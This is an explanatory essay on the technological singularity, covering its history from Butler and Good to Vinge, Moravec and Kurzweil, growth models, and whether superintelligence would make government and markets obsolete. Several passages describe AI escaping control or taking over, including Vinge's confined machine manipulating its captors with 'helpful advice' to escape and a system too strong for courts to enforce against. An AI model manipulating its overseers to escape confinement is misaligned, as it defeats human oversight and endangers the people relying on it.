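# The technological singularity: the argument that self-improving machines would make government and markets obsolete

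## What the singularity argument claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast, or so strange, that human affairs cannot continue in their present form. In the usual account, people build artificial intelligence (AI) that is good at designing machines, those machines design better ones, and people can no longer keep up. The statistician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the term "singularity" for what it might lead to. Some writers also claim that government and markets, the two main ways millions of strangers live and work together, would then become obsolete.

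These two claims need different evidence. Whether self-improving machines would outpace their makers depends on facts about research and computing, while whether they would then make government and markets obsolete depends on what those institutions are for and what they need in order to work.

Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the design of better AI, which contributes more in turn. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which capability rises far faster than before and passes the human level. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the explosion is the process and the singularity is the end state. Recursive self-improvement need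 not lead to an explosion. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term even for cases where humans still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change and the moment when acceleration ends and growth begins to slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already sorted the discussion into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supports his work. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

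The accelerating-change school, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that people intuitively expect about as much change in future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that the past is a poor guide because advances in technology speed up later ones. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive.

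Vinge's school treats the singularity as an event horizon, a line past which prediction fails. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a world with something more intelligent in it would differ in kind from this one. The strong version of this view holds that nobody can predict anything about that world, because predicting what a superior mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who cannot predict any of the moves can still tell who will win.

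The third school, that of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point. If the average were 0.9, the first improvement would lead to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten before the process died out. If it were 1.1, the process would keep growing, either without end or until it met a physical limit.

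Yudkowsky's main observation was that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon claim, under which such forecasts are impossible, and the intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would outpace the trend. A smooth record of past progress is therefore weak support for a runaway intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly separates a loose sense of the term (ever faster change with unpredictable results) from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense between them.

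### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same. If it doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold every twenty years. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The quantity then approaches infinity at a definite date, and mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

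Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration in a 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes. It assumes that "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year's worth of thinking at human speed, so a machine running twice as fast completes two in one calendar year. Once AIs as capable as humans take over computer design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, add up to exactly 4 years.

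| Doublings | Total growth | If every doubling takes two years | If each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20 years | 4 years, less a day and a half |

The example assumes that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. When Yudkowsky put the idea to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, Robin Hanson (1996), now an economist, raised two objections. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim that computer power doubles every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. The second objection is more fundamental. Suppose that one of the first two years is spent building and testing chips, and that this work always takes a year, however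 fast the designers think. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, never less than one, so there is no four-year limit. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and according to Chalmers he no longer endorses its 2021 date for the singularity or its reasoning from hardware trends.

Growth does not have to produce a singularity, even if its doubling time keeps shrinking. If successive doublings take 2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit. Ord draws attention to growth of this kind, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

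Sandberg found few if any people who thought infinite progress plausible, and both he and Ord treat the date at which such a model reaches infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied a similar model to human population in *Doomsday* (1960). They calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, but that pattern did not continue. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the case as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, citing 2019 United Nations projections in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbola that fits the past well can still fail as a forecast, and an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to last while capability rises by several orders of magnitude.

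Yudkowsky's example concerns only speed, and Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, though each would help the other along. In recent economic work, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) returns to this distinction. It defines efficiency as research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The paper argues that numbers alone are not enough, because it is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

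### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for the obsolescence of government and markets has four premises.

1. AI comes to match human AI researchers.
2. Its improvements feed back into AI research strongly enough for progress to accelerate.
3. The result far exceeds the collective ability of humanity.
4. Government and markets work only at human speed, with human labour and with power roughly dispersed.

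The first three premises closely resemble an argument by Chalmers, which goes from human-level AI to AI beyond any human and ends at superintelligence. The fourth premise, a claim about politics and economics, extends the argument from machines to institutions.

The first premise is already partly met. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes some version of the self-improvement loop as operating today, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. But there is no agreed measure of how much of the research AI has taken over. To match human researchers, AI must also match them at the whole job. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the remaining tenth at the old pace, research goes only ten times faster.

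*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the second premise into two parts: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. Nobody disputes that such a loop can exist, but researchers disagree about how strong it would be, and they define an explosion differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines it as a loop that results in exponential growth. That is a lower bar than a shrinking doubling time, and Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses a more demanding test, whether progress would speed up with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant.

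Present systems give some reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues report that most loops in which a language model improves itself without outside help level off after a few rounds, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites chess, where computing power and algorithms improved exponentially over more than thirty years while the programs' playing strength rose in a straight line. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the post measures strength in Elo points, a scale on which each additional 100-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential curve in odds, and nobody knows which of the two better resembles skill at research.

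The third premise requires machines to outthink all of humanity together, not just any single person. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines that his laboratory completes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running until Monday. At a million times human speed, it has over 8,200 years to think. Over the same weekend, however, the eight billion people alive have more than 65 million years between them. The machine has only as much thinking time as a million people. It has the advantage of being able to follow a single train of thought for eight millennia, but outdoing everyone together would take a great many such machines or a difference in the quality of their thinking.

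The fourth premise says that government and markets could not survive the loss of certain human conditions. Government makes common rules and enforces them, including on people who would rather not comply. Markets coordinate people who need not know or like one another. A rising price gives buyers a reason to use less of something and sellers a reason to supply more, property settles who may decide what happens to a thing, and contracts let strangers rely on each other's promises. Both institutions do currently depend on human conditions. Laws and lawsuits take months or years. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and most households live by selling their work. Courts can enforce judgments because no private party is stronger than the state. But the fact that government and markets developed under these conditions does not show that they could not survive without them.

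### Four senses of "obsolete"

An institution can be *too slow*. If a regulator spends eighteen months writing a rule for one type of AI system, three newer generations may have replaced that system by the time the rule takes effect. Ord notes that larger jumps between successive models would make this worse, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

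An institution can become obsolete when something else does its job better. Suppose an AI planner allocates steel, electricity and lorries with less waste than prices do. No one would have to abolish the steel market, because firms would leave it for the better service, much as engineers gave up slide rules for electronic calculators.

A government can be obsolete in the sense that it is powerless against one actor. For example, a court might order a company to shut down a system, and the company might refuse, with the system strong enough to defeat any police force or army sent to enforce the order. The extreme case is a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government would be a singleton, so government could continue in that form after today's governments end.

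A market can also keep running without most humans. AI-managed firms trade with and sue one another, prices move, and contracts hold, but most people earn nothing and have no part in the decisions. An economist looking only at the trade figures might think the market was very healthy.

Separating these senses makes it easier to see how the first three premises could be true and the fourth false. A regulator could use AI examiners to work at the speed of the firms it regulates. Several superintelligent systems with different owners, none able to defeat the others, would still have reasons to trade and to seek a way of settling disputes. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses Hanson's scenario in which an economy of emulated human workers doubles in size within months and markets continue to operate. A large lead for one party would most threaten this outcome. Ord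 expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all result more likely by widening the gap between the front-runner and a rival a few months behind.

Government may also act before any explosion begins. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters", and he lists active prevention as one defeater. Ord's possible restrictions include legislation, monthly limits on the rise in capability, and enforced pauses. If government used such measures successfully, the second premise would fail.

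Government and markets could also break down without superintelligence. States have collapsed and currencies have become worthless for reasons unrelated to machines. AI could add to the causes even if it improved at a steady pace or had stopped improving. If systems no better than a competent employee took over most jobs across thirty years, wages and the taxes on them could shrink until government and markets ran without most humans. Well before that, a small group with reliable drones and good surveillance might ignore the courts.

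## Accelerating history and the ultraintelligent machine, 1863–1965

Good's intelligence explosion combined the idea that machines might surpass their makers with the idea that history was speeding up. For most of the century before him, different writers had worked on these ideas separately.

### Machines as successors

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler described machines as a new kind of life, descended from the lever and the pulley and evolving far faster than animals ever had. People drove this evolution by keeping the machines that worked best and steadily giving them more power to regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.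 He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, though they might live quite comfortably. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

Butler's machines gain power over people without needing to outthink them, because people come to depend on the machines and spend their lives tending them. He noticed that machines already helped to make other machines, but human makers still decided what to build next and how quickly, so he did not describe a runaway process. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the idea. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he took the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs that extend their owners' powers. He returned to the first idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that destroyed most of its machines before they could take over.

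Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He proposed building a machine that learned from experience, much as a child does. Once machines began to learn this way, he thought, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage. Turing also predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were mistaken, because trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do.

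Turing's lecture shifted Butler's worry from engines to minds and gave reasons why machine minds might surpass human ones. He described machines improving through learning and conversation, but not designing their own successors, and his only indication of how fast this would happen was the word "soon".

### Henry Adams and John von Neumann on acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams estimated in *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, that the power people obtained from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Such exponential growth has no built-in end date, but Adams still expected it to strain society. He predicted that an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power and face problems beyond anything earlier societies had known. He wrote that the human mind had always adapted so far, but now it would need to jump.

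Henry Adams tried to date the end of this acceleration in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed, by a loose analogy with the physics of attraction, that the length of each phase of history in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last about 17 years, until 1917, and the Ethereal Phase about four more, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

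The rule fails even as arithmetic, because the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years. The Electric Phase would then have ended in 1905 and thought would have reached its limit within another year, before Adams wrote the essay. Even in years, the rule gives no end date, because repeated square roots approach one and the phases would continue forever at about a year each. Adams got a date only by stopping after the Ethereal Phase.

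John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early computers, gave the idea its name. In a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. This technical sense would suit a claim about unpredictability better than one about infinite growth, but nobody knows whether von Neumann intended it.

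The remark is one recollected sentence without an argument, and it concerned technology in general. When Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Von Neumann published his own argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay reposted by the website Fabius Maximus (2018). He held that the industrial revolution had depended since the mid-eighteenth century on room to expand as a safety factor. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of decisions, so faster technology mainly let people act over larger areas in the same time. A government with railways and telegraphs, for example, could manage a continent as quickly as it had once managed a province. By the twentieth century this expansion was reaching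 the limits of the Earth's size, and a weapon built in one country could threaten all the others. Von Neumann was already asking whether political institutions could cope with acceleration, and his answer did not depend on thinking machines. He did not think banning technology would solve the problem and hoped instead for a long series of small, correct decisions.

### The doomsday formula

Two years after Ulam's tribute, *Science* published *Doomsday*, a paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois whose forecast contained an actual singularity.

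In the simplest model of population, growth is proportional to the number of people, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists often also assume that crowding lowers the growth rate, so that a colony of bacteria in a dish follows an S-curve and levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that the growth rate of a human population rises with its size. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population could act together against nature and improve its living conditions. They let the growth rate rise as a power of the population and estimated the exponent from the data. Michael Kremer later built a similar feedback between population and technology into a model of economic growth.

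The data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. For the start of 1960, the bracket is 66.87, and raising it to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people, about 7 per cent below the true figure of 3 billion. That was also the typical error across the whole dataset.

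Because the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before 2026.87. The formula puts the first doubling after 1960 in about 1994, the second in about 2010 and the third in about 2018. The famous date, 13 November 2026, is 0.87 of the way through that year. Naming a day was partly a joke, since the fit was uncertain by five and a half years either way.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Approximate actual population (billions) |
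|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicts an infinite population in 2026, a year in which the world has about 8.3 billion people. But the forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, on the physics blog mokslasplius.lt, dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

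The population growth rate had fallen below the formula's rate much earlier, in the mid-1970s. The formula requires growth to keep accelerating, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined. The total stayed above the curve for another twenty years only because it was already ahead. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The title was true of the total, but the growth rate had been falling for about two decades.

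The model failed because people chose smaller families as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread. In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average, and they now have a little over two. The physics blog instead blames the model's lack of any limit on resources, but scarcity is a poor explanation because birth rates fell furthest in countries that were rich and well fed. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that a stable population would need families of just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve and discussed laws and heavy taxes as ways to bring it about. Some governments did use coercion, China's above all, but in most countries families got smaller without it.

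The 1960 paper made its forecast confidently because its data covered nearly two thousand years and doomsday was only 4 per cent further on. But most of a hyperbola's growth comes in that last 4 per cent. Population had doubled only a handful of times over the period the data covered, and the formula required it to double without limit in the next 67 years. The forecast therefore extrapolated population far beyond the data, into a range where nobody had evidence that the feedback would still work.

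*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defends hyperbolas as useful models that may hold for part of a process. If capability levelled off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, a hyperbola could accurately describe nearly everything that mattered. World population, by contrast, doubled only about once more after 1960 before it fell behind the hyperbolic curve.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

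Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked there about intelligent machines and a chess-playing computer. Good contributed the idea that such a machine could itself design machines.

Good first set out this argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a good enough machine existed, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He also expected the transition to be very short, because he thought no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to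 the critical size. That assumption has not held up, since chess programs, translation software and language models all became useful without matching human ability in every area.

The well-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), though most of that paper is a theory of how networks of nerve cells might store meaning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind.

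The first inference is hard to fault because it follows from the definition. A machine that is better than anyone at every intellectual activity is better than anyone at designing machines. The definition compares it only with individuals, though, and large teams design computers. The definition also covers only intellectual work, so it leaves open how long people would take to build and test the machine's designs.

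*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implicitly assumes that the design process can repeat, with each machine designing the next. But repetition alone is not enough, because each new machine may be harder to design than the last.

Suppose that each machine is twice as good at design as the one before, and that the first takes a year to produce its successor. If each design is also twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year. If each design is three times as hard, the generations take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows. If each design is only one and a half times as hard, they take 1 year, 0.75, 0.56 and so on, and infinitely many generations take a total of four years. Good's unstated premise is that skill at design grows faster than the difficulty of design. Chalmers later stated a premise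 of this kind explicitly, and economists have since worked out formal conditions for an explosion.

Good came nearest to defending it in a remark about cost. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one built "at double the cost" could probably exhibit ultraintelligence. He had made a similar suggestion three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), where he wrote that the expensive step was from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby, and that a small further percentage would lead to the baby Newton and beyond.

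This has some force, since Newton's brain cannot have been very different physically from other people's. But it covers only the step from ordinary to exceptional intelligence, and an explosion needs many more. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good suggested that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, though he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. An editor added that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. None of this refutes the argument, but it makes "unquestionably" much too strong.

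The paragraph ends with Good's most famous sentence, which calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers nearly always drop the condition, and the quotation in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it. Dropping it makes the sentence sound like a promise, when Good is admitting that he does not know how to control such a machine and hopes to learn from the machine itself. That hope is close to circular, because a machine has to be fairly well controlled already before anyone can trust its advice on control.

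Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In the 1962 essay he had guessed 1978.

### What Good expected for work and government

In the 1958 lecture, Good had said that people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He did not say how people without work would get an income.

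Good wrote more about institutions in his 1962 essay. He expected machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment through the efficiency of the robots they designed. They would therefore need to offer political and economic advice to make up for these problems. He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. Good called this a possible route to world government.

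Government survives in this scenario, and even grows, but it would rely on a single source of advice that no official could check. It might become what the modern debate calls a singleton. The summit is the weak point of the scenario, because Good gave no reason why machines built by rivals, each presumably to serve its own side, would agree to merge.

The 1965 paper is less specific. Good expected society to change unimaginably, and thought the machines might solve the social problems they created as well as older ones. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, but conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

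By the end of his life, Good seems to have expected the ultraintelligent machine to harm humanity. In 1998 he prepared a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant, after Good's death.

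Barrat is the only source for the note, but he quotes it directly and says how he got it. He presents it as a complete reversal, which slightly overstates the change, because Good had mentioned extermination forty years earlier. Good's view of international rivalry changed more clearly. In 1962 he trusted the American and Russian machines to settle it between themselves. In 1998 he gave international competition as the reason people would be unable to stop the machines from taking over.

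## Putting a date on the singularity, 1983–2005

Good based his dates on guesses about how quickly research would progress. In the 1980s, forecasters began to base theirs on the price of computing, which had been falling steadily for decades. They estimated the computing power of a human brain, then extended the price trend to find the year when a machine that powerful would become affordable.

Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, revived von Neumann's word before anyone attached a year to it. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding, like the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He was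 partly complaining as a novelist, because he thought an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff proposed a timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He had spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He thought the slowest step would be a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. Self-improving machines could follow within five or ten years of the theory, and machines of roughly human ability in mathematics and science a few years later. After about another decade there could be ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists.

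His model describes what happens next, and it makes three assumptions:

- The price of computing halves every four years if the research community stays the same size.
- The price falls in proportion to the size of that community, so twice as many researchers halve it in two years.
- Artificial researchers count the same as human ones, and someone spends a fixed sum each year on building more.

Let c be the size of the research community, with the human community counted as 1, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending, measured by how much of a community it would buy at the starting price. Then

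dc/dt = R x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A c

where A is 0.173, the value that gives a four-year halving time when c is 1. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces the runaway. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more researchers.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of ordinary progress would cut that about a thousandfold, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would add a tenth of a community in the first year, so R is 0.1. Solving the equation with that value gives these figures:

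| Years after the start | Size of research community | Computing power per dollar | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 8.1 | 4 | 14 | 1 year |
| 9.6 | 8 | 56 | 6 months |
| 10.3 | 16 | 220 | 3 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |

The community takes 5.3 years to double, then 2.8, then 1.4, then 0.7. It becomes infinite after about 11 years, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". That point falls in about 2036, after forty years of waiting from 1985 and eleven of growth. The budget makes surprisingly little difference. The growth takes a little over four and a half years with ten times as much money, and about 21 with a tenth as much.

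Like Sandberg and Ord after him, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down before reaching it, and he claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to giving humanity relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, space travel and computers in a single year. But his model reaches hundredfold growth only about six weeks before the infinity point, so even this claim needs the equations to hold almost until he expected them to fail. Reaching that growth also requires computing to become 8,700 times cheaper in 11 years, a drop that would take more than fifty years at the old pace.

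The weakest assumption is that every halving of the price of computing takes the same amount of research. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Moore's law, the trend by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, has needed more and more labour and capital to continue. If each halving took twice as much research as the one before, Solomonoff's equations would give exponential growth, with the community doubling about every five years and no infinity point.

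### Moravec and the price of a brain

Solomonoff's figure for the brain was a guess, and in an afterthought he acknowledged that it might be three to ten times too low. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate the figure from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best.

In his 1998 paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had estimated 10¹³ and forecast that a $10 million supercomputer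 would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

This method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, which not everyone accepted. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where most participants agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought a single nerve cell might do far more computing than people supposed, which would leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power keeps doubling every two years, closing the smaller gap takes 20 years and closing the larger takes about 66, so a disagreement by a factor of ten million moves the date by less than half a century.

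Moravec later built his own model of machines designing faster machines, and found that speed did not have to grow exponentially to produce a singularity. If the first generation takes a year to design its successor and the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 1 year, ¼ of a year, ⅑ of a year and so on, which adds up to less than 20 months however many there are. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, so there is no end date.

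The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's higher figure in 2005, but nobody knew how to make them think. His extrapolation was a reasonable guide to hardware, but it gave no basis for estimating how long the software would take.

### Vinge's window, 2005–2030

In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, since republished by The Decoder, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely.

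Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and surpass human intelligence, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and he based his range of dates on the hardware trend. He was also more confident because one route could fail without ruling out the others.

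Vinge's reasoning implies a later window than the one he gave. Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032, which is almost exactly Vinge's range. But that estimate is for hardware that merely equals the brain. Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

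Vinge thought that enhancing people would be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested, for example, letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If other kinds of work go the same way, enhancement will be a stage on the way to AI rather than an alternative to it.

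Vinge based his claim that prediction would fail on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests variations on living animals, while people can ask "what if?" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that did this faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kevin Kelly in Wired, Vinge said that a person grown a million or a billion times greater would resemble their present self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg.

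The analogy works better for some superhuman minds than for others. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". Such a machine would think in familiar ways, and people could still reason about what it wanted. "Strong" superhumanity would need a better kind of mind, because running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years of dog time would probably produce no human insight. Vinge's case for unpredictability concerns the strong kind, and the hardware trend gives no information about that.

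Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, no one could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the countries able to build such machines, especially if each could check what the others were doing.

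Vinge was equally doubtful about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules, so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the captors would give the prisoner nearly two years to think, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. The example assumes that the captors act on the advice, but they would have little reason to keep the machine if they never did. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build a more capable one without them.

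Vinge was less sure that the singularity would happen at all. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but not a certain one, and said the word did not have to mean that anything became infinite. More than a dozen years after the essay, he told *Reason* magazine that he stood by the range of dates he had given in it, and named nuclear war as the thing most likely to prevent the singularity.

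### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge had given a range of dates for the singularity, but Kurzweil proposed a general law of technological progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each generation of technology provides the tools to make the next, so progress is exponential. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes this as a claim that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

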